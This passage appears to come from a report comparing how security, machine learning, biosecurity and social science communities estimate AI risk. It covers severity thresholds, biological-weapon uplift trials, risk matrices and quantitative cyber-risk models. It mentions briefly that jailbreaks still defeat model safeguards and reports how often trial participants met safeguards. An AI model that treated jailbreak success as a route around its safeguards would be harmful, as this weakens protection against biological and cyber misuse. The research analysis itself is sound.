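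They also compare the results with forecasting tournaments, in which the probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. The survey's highest figure, 21.5 per cent, is about 60 times the top of that range. But the tournaments' example of a catastrophe was 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the survey, and a consistent forecaster can't rate the larger disaster as more likely than the smaller one. The gap therefore doesn't show whether the two groups disagree, or by how much.

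The survey's results were within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms, which Saeri and colleagues regard as broadly consistent. This is weak support, though, because the platform question they cite uses a different threshold. That threshold is 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, which is a thousand times lower than the survey's in deaths and twice as high in money.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That is convincing for a million deaths but less obvious for a $100 billion loss spread across the world economy, and the survey cannot separate the two. A probability from participants for each area of harm would be more useful to a regulator, although the questionnaire was already long, with 24 risks and two scenarios.

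### Sorting 1,725 risks

The survey's list of risks comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that Peter Slattery and colleagues built from 74 earlier classifications of AI risk. They extracted 1,725 risks and sorted most of them into seven domains with 24 subdomains:

- discrimination and toxicity (3 subdomains)
- privacy and security (2)
- misinformation (2)
- malicious actors and misuse (3)
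- human–computer interaction (2)
- socioeconomic and environmental harm (6)
- AI system safety, failures and limitations (6)

A separate scheme in the repository classifies each risk by whether a person or an AI system causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after the system is deployed.

The 24 subdomains include causes, capabilities and outcomes. "Competitive dynamics" is a cause, since a race between developers harms people only by leading to something else, such as the release of an unsafe model. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities that a model may have without anyone using them. "Inequality and unemployment" is an outcome. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, some subdomains describe part of a scenario and others describe a consequence.

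One disaster can therefore belong to several subdomains. Suppose two companies race to release models, regulators fail to keep up, and one of the models is very good at hacking. Criminals use it to shut down hospitals. This disaster would involve competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Slattery and colleagues assigned each risk to the most relevant subdomain but did not treat the subdomains as mutually exclusive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also notes that the repository has many overlapping entries.

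The overlap does little harm when someone uses the repository as a checklist, because an assessor who meets the hospital scenario under four headings is less likely to miss it. The overlap matters more when researchers attach probabilities. Saeri and colleagues told readers to put harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon under weapons and cyberattacks, and harm that could come from misuse, misalignment or accident under dangerous capabilities. They accept that the two subdomains overlap in practice. If most experts had AI-assisted attacks in mind for both, the figures of 21.5 and 21.0 per cent are largely two estimates of the same thing.

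A ranking of such categories is also hard to act on. Competitive dynamics ranks above inequality, but inequality is one of the results of a race, so a government can't treat preventing them as a choice between separate problems.

### Starting from the people harmed

Renee Shelby and colleagues took a different approach in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023). "Sociotechnical" means that the harm comes from a technology and its social setting together. From a review of 172 publications, they derived five types of harm, which the benefits office can illustrate:

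| Type of harm | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Representational | The system labels shaky handwriting "suspicious", which reinforces a prejudice about disabled people |
| Allocative | An applicant who qualifies does not get the money |
| Quality of service | Applicants with a tremor have to appeal more often than others |
| Interpersonal | An abusive former partner finds an applicant's address in leaked records |
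| Social system | People stop trusting public offices to treat them fairly |

Every type of harm on Shelby and colleagues' list is something that happens to people or to their society, so the list would not include a race between companies. In the MIT repository, much of the office's problem would fall under "unequal performance across groups", which describes how the system behaves. Shelby and colleagues separate the extra work of appealing from the loss of the money, and these two harms need different remedies.

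Shelby and colleagues' list of harms has its own limits for risk assessment. One wrongful refusal can cause several types of harm, so counting types would exaggerate it. The types also don't indicate how severe a harm is, and assessors can't use a list of harms to spot a dangerous new ability before it hurts anyone. An assessor could use the repository to look for causes and the list to describe their effects.

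### Harm without an incident

Suppose 1,000 offices adopt the benefits system, and in each one, ten people a year lose help with their rent because an appeal comes too late. After five years, 50,000 people have lost this help. If each has lost $5,000, their losses total $250 million.

This is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many people it affects, because there is no single incident and the model has not done any of the three things on the law's list. It is also far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold. On the survey's scale, the financial loss is "severe", but the column for unequal treatment classes "clear to systemic discrimination" as "minor" harm, so the rating depends on which column the assessor uses.

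None of these thresholds accounts for how unevenly the harm falls. If the refusals follow the same pattern as the first office's mistakes, about 30,000 of the 50,000 people have a tremor, although people with a tremor make up only 2 per cent of applicants. The total loss would be the same $250 million if it were spread evenly.

Harm to institutions can be even harder to place on a severity scale. The survey's scale rates "slight irregularities" as "negligible", so if a government uses AI to make each election slightly less fair than the last, every step may count as negligible. After 20 years, there may be no real opposition left, but a five-year survey would cover only a quarter of that period.

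To track a risk under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires, among other conditions, that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow loss of democracy might qualify if nobody could reverse it, but the framework's definition of severe harm mentions only death, injury and economic damage. OpenAI's separate framework for meeting new laws does include election interference, under "harmful manipulation". The company says that it is still at an early stage in assessing this risk, and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. Researchers who build risk models have also concentrated on more sudden harms. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, for example, excludes job losses and algorithmic bias from its scope, though it notes that some of its questions may apply to them.

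Thresholds based on a single incident have a practical advantage. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and nobody could apply that deadline to a decade of rising inequality. Laws on discrimination and employment may suit gradual harms better. Under a single-incident threshold, a developer can truthfully report "no catastrophic risk" for the benefits system. The statement misleads only if readers take it to mean that the system does no serious harm.

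The survey's results show that a broader scale can capture gradual harm. Environmental harm and inequality were among the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent with mitigations, even though Saeri and colleagues thought participants might find security disasters easier to picture. But none of the scale's ten areas covered harm to AI systems themselves, and Saeri and colleagues caution that the low ratings for "AI welfare" do not mean experts considered it unimportant.

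### The case for a common scale

Governments and companies can't address every risk at once, so they have to compare different kinds of harm. Without a common scale, they still make the comparison whenever they set a budget, but nobody else can see how. A common scale also makes it harder to ignore a harm on the grounds that it belongs to another department or profession.

Money is the most familiar candidate for measuring severity. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that it should require the same for the most severe AI risks. This would be most useful for damage that insurers already cover, such as destroyed property. To include deaths, someone has to choose a price for them, and people who lose a right may not accept any price for it.

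Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management standards call for comparable scales but do not require a single value. They warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use it to compare fields or allocate resources. They add that discrimination and human rights harms are hard to estimate clearly, even with ratings in words.

A reasonable compromise is to report deaths, injuries, money and damage to rights separately, with the period and the people affected, and to have the decision-maker publish the weights used to combine them. Suppose a regulator can afford only one of two safeguards. One would prevent 10,000 deaths, and the other would prevent a $5 billion loss. Both harms are "severe" on the Delphi survey's scale, so the rating doesn't help the regulator choose. At $20 million per death, preventing the deaths is worth $200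 billion and is the better choice. At $100,000 per death, it is worth only $1 billion, and the regulator would prevent the financial loss instead. The choice changes at $500,000 per death, and publishing the value used lets the public dispute it.

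## What counts as evidence of a risk

The four communities trust different kinds of evidence that a harm could happen. Security researchers want a working exploit, and machine learning researchers want a benchmark score or a controlled comparison. Biosecurity specialists rely on laboratory trials, expert judgement and restricted intelligence, and social scientists rely on incidents, interviews and fieldwork. Researchers have used several of these methods to study whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and their results seem to conflict.

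### One case or a rate

An exploit is code or a series of steps that takes advantage of a flaw. Anyone with the same software can run it and quickly confirm that the flaw is real. Like a red team's single success, it proves that a failure can happen but doesn't show how often it will.

An incident proves that harm has happened outside a test. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites the AI Incident Database, which contains more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. To turn that count into a rate, researchers would need to know how many incidents went unreported and how often people used the same systems safely. The database also provides little evidence about harms that have never happened.

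A benchmark gives a rate for the model alone. To learn what people can do with a model, researchers compare people who have the AI with people who don't, ideally in a randomised trial. Because chance decides who gets the AI in such a trial, any difference between the groups' results is due to the AI or to luck. The result applies only to the tasks, people and models in the trial.

### Relative uplift, absolute uplift and marginal risk

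Such trials measure uplift, which can be relative or absolute. Let p₀ be the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it. Then

relative uplift = p₁ / p₀

absolute uplift = p₁ − p₀

Suppose AI raises the success rate of novices from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, and that of trained teams from 40 to 60 per cent. The relative uplift is 4 for the novices and 1.5 for the teams. But per 100 attempts, AI adds an average of 0.3 successes for the novices and 20 for the teams. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) make a similar point about governments in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. A well-equipped state programme may get little relative uplift from AI, yet a modest improvement there could matter more in absolute terms.

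The choice of baseline matters here, as it does with company thresholds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model with a baseline AI model that anyone can download, and calls the new model's marginal contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial".

If novices succeed at a task 5 per cent of the time with a search engine, 17 per cent with a free AI model and 18 per cent with a new one, the new model's uplift is 13 percentage points over the search engine but only 1 point over the free model. A developer deciding whether to withhold the new model needs the 1-point figure. A government that wants to know how far AI has changed the problem needs the 13-point figure, and calling the uplift "immaterial" would badly mislead it.

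Marginal risk, the risk that an AI system adds to what existing tools already allow, depends on more than uplift. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the added harm from each kind of attack as

added harm = N₁ × p₁ × h₁ − N₀ × p₀ × h₀

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *p* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from each success, with AI (1) and without it (0). An uplift trial helps to estimate only the change in *p*.

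For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues could start from an estimate of worldwide damage, about $500 billion a year with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They had to supply many other inputs themselves and present these as illustrations. When they tried the same method on biological attacks, they found the evidence too limited to support a threshold.

### The early null results

The first controlled studies of AI and biological weapons found little uplift. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement over the internet alone. The research organisation RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without AI and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026)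 gives the p-value as 0.64, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64 per cent of the time.

RAND used models from the summer of 2023, so its result is out of date. By 2025, the leading model correctly answered 43.8 per cent of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about solving problems in laboratory work. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities got 22.1 per cent right.

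### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use that ability. The study gave 57 people eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked only with AI or only without it. Everyone could use the internet.

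The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. This number is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in each group. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, so relative uplift as defined above was about 3.5, and absolute uplift was about 12 percentage points. All these figures describe a large effect, but a reader who sees only "4.16 times" may not realise that novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

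On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so these results do not show that novices with AI match experts with AI.

AI working alone often did better than novices using it. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 per cent by itself, while novices using AI scored 25.3 per cent. On another task set, AI did not help. The researchers suspect this is because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it.

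Participants knew whether they had AI, which could have affected their effort, and a few found test questions online. The study's main limitation is that all the work took place on a computer.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a safe three-day procedure with common bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI and one of the five without it completed the procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still get at least three of the four first-attempt successes about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck.

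The researchers distinguish "real uplift", the ability to carry out a procedure, from an improvement in knowledge. They think people and circumstances vary too much for tests of statistical significance to make sense in such studies. They recommend recording in detail where people succeed or fail and how AI contributes, which is closer to how social scientists work than to how machine learning researchers do.

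Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial for the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants access to either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. Assessors did not know who had used AI, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance.

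That measure was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it did so. AI users did better at growing cells, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also generally got further through the steps of each task. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it should be given less weight than the result on the measure they had registered.

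| Study | People | Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Correct answers on computer-based tasks | Over 17% | About 5% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Finished the procedure on the first attempt | 60% | 20% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

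Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies. The Los Alamos novices, for example, followed an easier procedure, so the rows do not show that they were more skilled than the others.

### Two readings of the same results

A benchmark specialist may conclude from these studies that AI's biological ability is already high and that novices have yet to learn how to use it. The models beat virologists on a hard test and did better alone than when novices used them. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40 per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded an image to it. On this reading, more practised users could exceed the 5.2 per cent completion rate.

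Over eight weeks, people who could use several of the world's best models finished the core tasks no more often than people with a search engine. A laboratory biologist may conclude that a lack of good answers was never the main obstacle. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does.

Part of the conflict comes from the word "uplift", which can mean better answers or more finished experiments. Both readers can agree that AI greatly improved novices' answers but did not detectably increase the number who completed the core laboratory tasks. They would still disagree about what stopped the novices who didn't finish.

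The biologist's explanation is tacit knowledge, which is skill or judgement that people gain through experience and find hard to put into words. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who work with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, object that the term covers very different things, including muscle memory, advice that experts could write down but seldom do, and knowledge spread across a team. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that people who treat all this as a single barrier overestimate the protection it gives.

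The distinction is useful because "AI cannot teach tacit knowledge" might be true of expert judgement but false of simple techniques. But more than nine in ten of Hong and colleagues' participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. Learning each technique quickly may not be enough to complete a long procedure.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence against both readings. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they examined the AI conversations and laboratory notebooks from the trial, focusing on one task in which participants had to make a choice at the computer before starting the laboratory work. By the original count, 56 people with AI chose correctly but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill. The notebooks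 showed that only 29 had used a choice and a method that could have worked. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate from 21 to 41 per cent.

The models had often given wrong advice, so the biologist was mistaken to assume that the answers were good, and the benchmark specialist was mistaken to blame only the novices. People who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory even with correct advice, so 41 per cent is an upper estimate of how many would have succeeded with it. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial therefore cannot show how much help a novice would get from AI at the end of 2026.

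### What specialists predicted

When no experiment can answer a question directly, biosecurity specialists often turn to expert judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median specialist put the annual risk at 0.3 per cent. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI had certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median respondent expected AI to match such a team only after 2030, but the researchers then tested existing models and found that AI had already done so.

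The specialists may no longer put the risk at 1.5 per cent, because they made that estimate when they thought the condition was years away. A specialist who learns that AI has already met the condition might raise the estimate, or might decide that the test is a worse indicator of danger than they had thought.

The institute also asked people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 77 people, including 30 "superforecasters" chosen for their record of accurate predictions.

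| Group | Predicted completion with AI | Predicted completion without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All respondents | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result. Only 17 of them took part, so their ranking is uncertain, but the median forecast in every group was too high. Respondents in the first survey had expected too little of AI on a written test, while those in the second expected too much of it in the laboratory. Researchers found both errors by later measuring what the specialists had estimated.

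The trial result changed opinions about the wider danger only a little. Among the 65 people who answered again, the median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and 30 of them did not change their answer. Parry and colleagues also asked about an imaginary repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeed with AI and 5 per cent succeed without it. The median estimate then rose to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated risk of an outbreak. This is consistent with Anterola and colleagues' formula, since many other things have to happen before a novice's laboratory skill leads to an outbreak.

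### "No evidence of risk" and "evidence of no risk"

A journalist could accurately write that the main result of Hong and colleagues' trial provided no evidence that AI helps novices. Many readers would take this to mean the trial showed that AI does not help novices, which is a much stronger claim.

A null result is better evidence for the stronger claim when the study has more power, meaning a higher probability of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of people without AI to finish the core tasks, but only 6.6 per cent did. They calculate that, because of this low rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the rate to about 12 per cent.

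Suppose an assessor thinks it equally probable that AI doubles the odds and that it has no effect. The probability of a result that is not statistically significant is 64 per cent if AI doubles the odds and about 95 per cent if it has no effect. After learning only that the result was not significant, the assessor should still give the doubling a probability of about 40 per cent. The AI group was in fact slightly behind, which lowers that probability somewhat further.

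Hong and colleagues' trial provides some evidence against a very large effect. Their pooled analysis suggests that mid-2025 AI probably made success on a typical task at most 2.6 times as likely. This upper bound is more informative than "no evidence of uplift", because a reader can decide whether an effect of that size would matter.

Evidence can also be missing because collecting it may be illegal. Bengio and colleagues explain that studying whether AI helps people develop weapons could breach national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to judge how well the results apply to weapons development.

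The same confusion can make a risk look larger. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, but their abstract states that most participants "reported little difficulty". A participant who never mentioned the safeguards may not have encountered any, in which case their silence is not evidence that the safeguards are easy to defeat.

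### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. Zhang and colleagues put it on governments and AI developers, who they argue should either show that released models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger safeguards.

In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the researchers behind the Active Site trial explains that developers could once help to rule out a risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. The models now do better than experts on most of them. Developers can therefore no longer point to low scores as evidence of safety, though a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous.

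A trial is slow by comparison. The one at Active Site took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Developers could release very little if they had to complete such a trial before every release. But if critics had to complete one before anyone added safeguards, the public could be using a dangerous model for a year before the results arrived.

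METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between. This would suit a model that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial finds a problem. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall every copy. Grey and Segerie similarly argue that if a catastrophe is irreversible, society cannot learn from it and do better next time. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more evidence before taking a step that nobody can undo.

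Precaution can do harm too, since a safeguard that blocks dangerous questions may also stop a scientist from getting help with a vaccine. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) argue that developers could restrict a small set of high-risk topics while leaving most biology open. A company can act on a risk before anyone has proved it. *BioTIER* reports that Google put precautionary safeguards on two Gemini models that it had judged to be below its threshold for dangerous capability.

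No trial can prove that a model gives no help, so a regulator who demands such proof in effect bans the model. A more workable rule would set a limit, such as a twofold increase in novices' success, and require evidence that the effect is smaller. Hong and colleagues' trial would not have met that standard, because its estimated range for the effect extends to a 2.62-fold increase.

### Publishing flaws and hiding pathogens

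Security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and then publish the details. Other researchers can then check the finding, and users learn that they need to install the fix. Publication may help some attackers, but a company can send a fix to millions of computers within days.

Developing a vaccine and giving it to everyone takes far longer than updating software, so a published method for causing harm with a pathogen could remain dangerous for years. Biosecurity specialists call such knowledge an information hazard and often withhold it. A security researcher used to seeing exploits may suspect that a biologist who withholds the details has weak evidence, and the biologist may think it reckless to ask for them.

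Neither field always follows one rule. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the methods behind their cryptography findings, and biologists publish most of their work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that some developers of specialised biology models publish only part of how their models work, to protect commercial value or prevent misuse. If AI agents can rebuild such a model from the published part, keeping the rest secret gives less protection.

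Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check claims that a risk is high or low. The 2025 edition of Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* notes that key evidence about malicious actors, the technical obstacles they face and AI safety assessments is confidential. An official with access to restricted intelligence may have good reason to be worried or reassured, but a reader without access can only decide whether to trust the official.

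Companies also control some of the evidence. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of concerning biology research involving Claude that Anthropic made public in September 2026. These cases are evidence that such use occurs, but not of how often it occurs. Outsiders cannot search Anthropic's conversations to check whether the five are typical.

In an outside reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues changed the explanation of an important result because they could read the participants' notebooks and conversations. Where publishing such records would be dangerous, vetted outsiders could examine them instead. The AI Security Institute already shares its findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments. This gives the public less assurance than open publication, but more than a company's word alone.

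### Evidence from interviews

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about how they regard evidence from people, including experiments, surveys, interviews and fieldwork. In every discipline compared, respondents valued such research more than they practised it. Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money. One interviewee had abandoned a study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a typical computational paper costs under $1,000.

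Technical and sociotechnical researchers both preferred studies of people to other methods, but technical researchers did so by a smaller margin, and they collaborated less with other disciplines. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be "easier to manipulate" than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher answered the common complaint about small samples by saying that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" with careful work and the right questions. Several technical researchers also criticized benchmarks, and one called the scale behind a typical score "totally arbitrary".

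Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", which is adding a few human participants to make a study look more valid. They recruited volunteers for their own interviews mainly through one conference, so people already interested in this kind of research were probably overrepresented.

About five hours of open discussion with five people was enough for Crabtree and colleagues to learn of the engineers who did not know their braking system used machine learning. The researchers did not observe the participants at work. They set no questions in advance, so that participants could raise risks the researchers had not thought of.

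The medical device company's chief data scientist said that developers can normally judge a new device by comparing it with an existing one. A device with a novel use of AI may have no such comparison and no agreed level of accuracy, so the data scientist has to devise a test, and the regulator may object to it. The former regulator described a related gap in the rules for classifying devices, which gave little guidance on automation. Software that recommends a treatment and waits for a doctor's approval differs from software that acts unless the doctor intervenes, but the rules did not make clear how to classify them. In both cases, the practitioners recognised a risk when they found that the usual procedure did not cover the system.

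Crabtree and colleagues argue that five people are not too few, because insight matters more than numbers in qualitative research. They are right for their purpose, since one clear example is enough to show that such a gap exists, just as one exploit is enough to show a flaw. Finding out how many developers face the same gap would take a larger study.

Crabtree and colleagues struggled to find even five people. Many of their project partners refused to discuss AI risks on the record, and the device company required a non-disclosure agreement and the right to approve what they published.

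## How errors of meaning pass into joint risk estimates

A joint assessment usually combines figures that other people produced into one rating or number. If the assessors misunderstand one of those figures, the result can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right.

### The risk matrix

The simplest joint tool is the risk matrix, a grid with probability categories along one side and severity categories along the other. Each cell has a rating such as "low" or "high". Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, quote an ISO standard that lists the method's strengths as ease of use and quick ranking. The standard also warns that ratings vary significantly between people, and that a matrix can't show how many low risks amount to a medium one.

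More seriously, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) proved that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance. Take a matrix in which frequency and severity are on scales from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 is high. A hazard is rated "high" if it is high on both scales, "medium" if it is high on only one, and "low" otherwise. Suppose that severe events are rarer than mild ones, with frequency and severity always adding up to 0.75.

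| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.14 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Hazard B has the lowest rating but the greatest risk. The same reversal affects every hazard that fits this pattern, because the product is above 0.125 for all the "low" ones and below 0.125 for all the "medium" ones. Using the matrix to decide which of a "low" and a "medium" hazard is worse would therefore always give the wrong answer for these hazards, while tossing a coin would give the right one half the time.

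The proof relies on frequency falling as severity rises. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that a matrix can also misrank risks when the two are unrelated, but not as badly. Vatanpour and colleagues expect the negative correlation to be common, since people work to make the worst events rare. They tested this on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread, and found a strong negative correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity. Even so, the infections with higher ratings did carry higher risks, although the "low" category alone covered a thousandfold range of risk. A reversal appeared only after the researchers added invented data points. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them. That conclusion is fair, because the proof shows that a matrix can fail badly but not how often it does.

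Cox also warned that different users can give opposite ratings to the same risk. In a mixed team, this can happen even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a jailbreak nearly always gets an answer from a chatbot but hardly ever leads to harm. A machine learning researcher who takes "likelihood" to mean the attack's success rate will choose the top row of the matrix, while a security specialist who takes it to mean the chance of a damaging attack this year will choose the bottom row. Readers who see only the finished matrix can't tell which meaning the rater used.

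### The SaferAI method

In December 2025, researchers at the organisation SaferAI proposed replacing such ratings with calculated estimates of harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four factors:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

This resembles FAIR, but the analysts estimate the factors both with and without AI. They first choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. Cybercrime alone has about 560 combinations, so they keep a few realistic ones that AI is likely to affect. They then divide each attack into steps, such as breaking into a network and moving through it.

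The analysts next estimate the baseline, which is the risk from attackers who get no useful help from AI. They use incident reports, case studies and other statistics, and an expert reviews the result. To check that such reviews work, the analysts once gave a reviewer false values for three of twelve probabilities, and the reviewer objected to all three.

To estimate the effect of AI, the analysts choose a benchmark for each factor, rank its tasks by difficulty and select about five. They ask experts to imagine an AI model that can solve a given task, meaning it succeeds more than nine times in ten, but nothing harder. The experts then estimate, for example, how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to this model could develop a certain kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that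 range. The experts then discuss their answers and may revise them. This process takes up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, but it avoids using a benchmark score directly as a probability of harm.

Finally, a computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times with different experts. The resulting distribution shows only how unsure the experts are about the average harm. If they all knew that an attack costing $10 million succeeds once a decade on average, the distribution would be a single point at $1 million a year. Actual losses would still be zero in most years and $10 million in some, so a company that mistook the distribution for a forecast of its yearly losses would set aside too little money.

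### What the cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the others, the researchers had a language model answer as five different cybersecurity experts.

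In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the estimated risk. The estimates were generally even higher for a future AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases, and AI did not consistently help either skilled or unskilled attackers more.

The estimated risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder these attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. A narrower range can lower the average without changing the best guess. For example, a 95 per cent chance of 10 attacks and a 5 per cent chance of 200 give an average of 19.5. If an expert ignores the small chance of 200, the average drops to 10. The decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

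In the scenario both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

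Some of the difficulties they report are about meaning. One human expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of its baseline value, apparently without taking the baseline into account. The word "attempt" was also ambiguous, because it could mean a phishing campaign, which can reach thousands of targets, or an attack on a single target. If 10 groups each run four campaigns a year of 1,000 emails, and one email in 1,000 leads to a break-in, the expected number of break-ins is 40 a year. An analyst who takes "attempts" to mean campaigns, but uses the success rate for emails, would get 0.04. In one scenario, the researchers dealt with this by basing the whole calculation on attacks on single targets.

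In their risk models, the researchers also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to an AI system's dangerous abilities. They could have included the chance of getting past the safeguards, but left it out because jailbreaks still work. Their estimates therefore describe the risk if safeguards fail, and a reader who applies them to a well-protected system will overstate its danger.

### Bayesian networks and independence

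Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a Bayesian network for cyber risk. This is a diagram in which each variable is a node, with arrows from each node to those whose probabilities depend on it. In their phishing example, the variables could include how realistic the messages are, how well attackers personalise them, and how effective the defences are. An analyst who learns something new about one variable can update the probabilities of all the others connected to it.

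SaferAI also stores its models as Bayesian networks, but it follows particular attacks from start to finish and has produced estimates. The Berkeley group starts from a risk threshold and works out what could cause AI to cross it. Its paper describes how to build a network but does not yet give a finished estimate.

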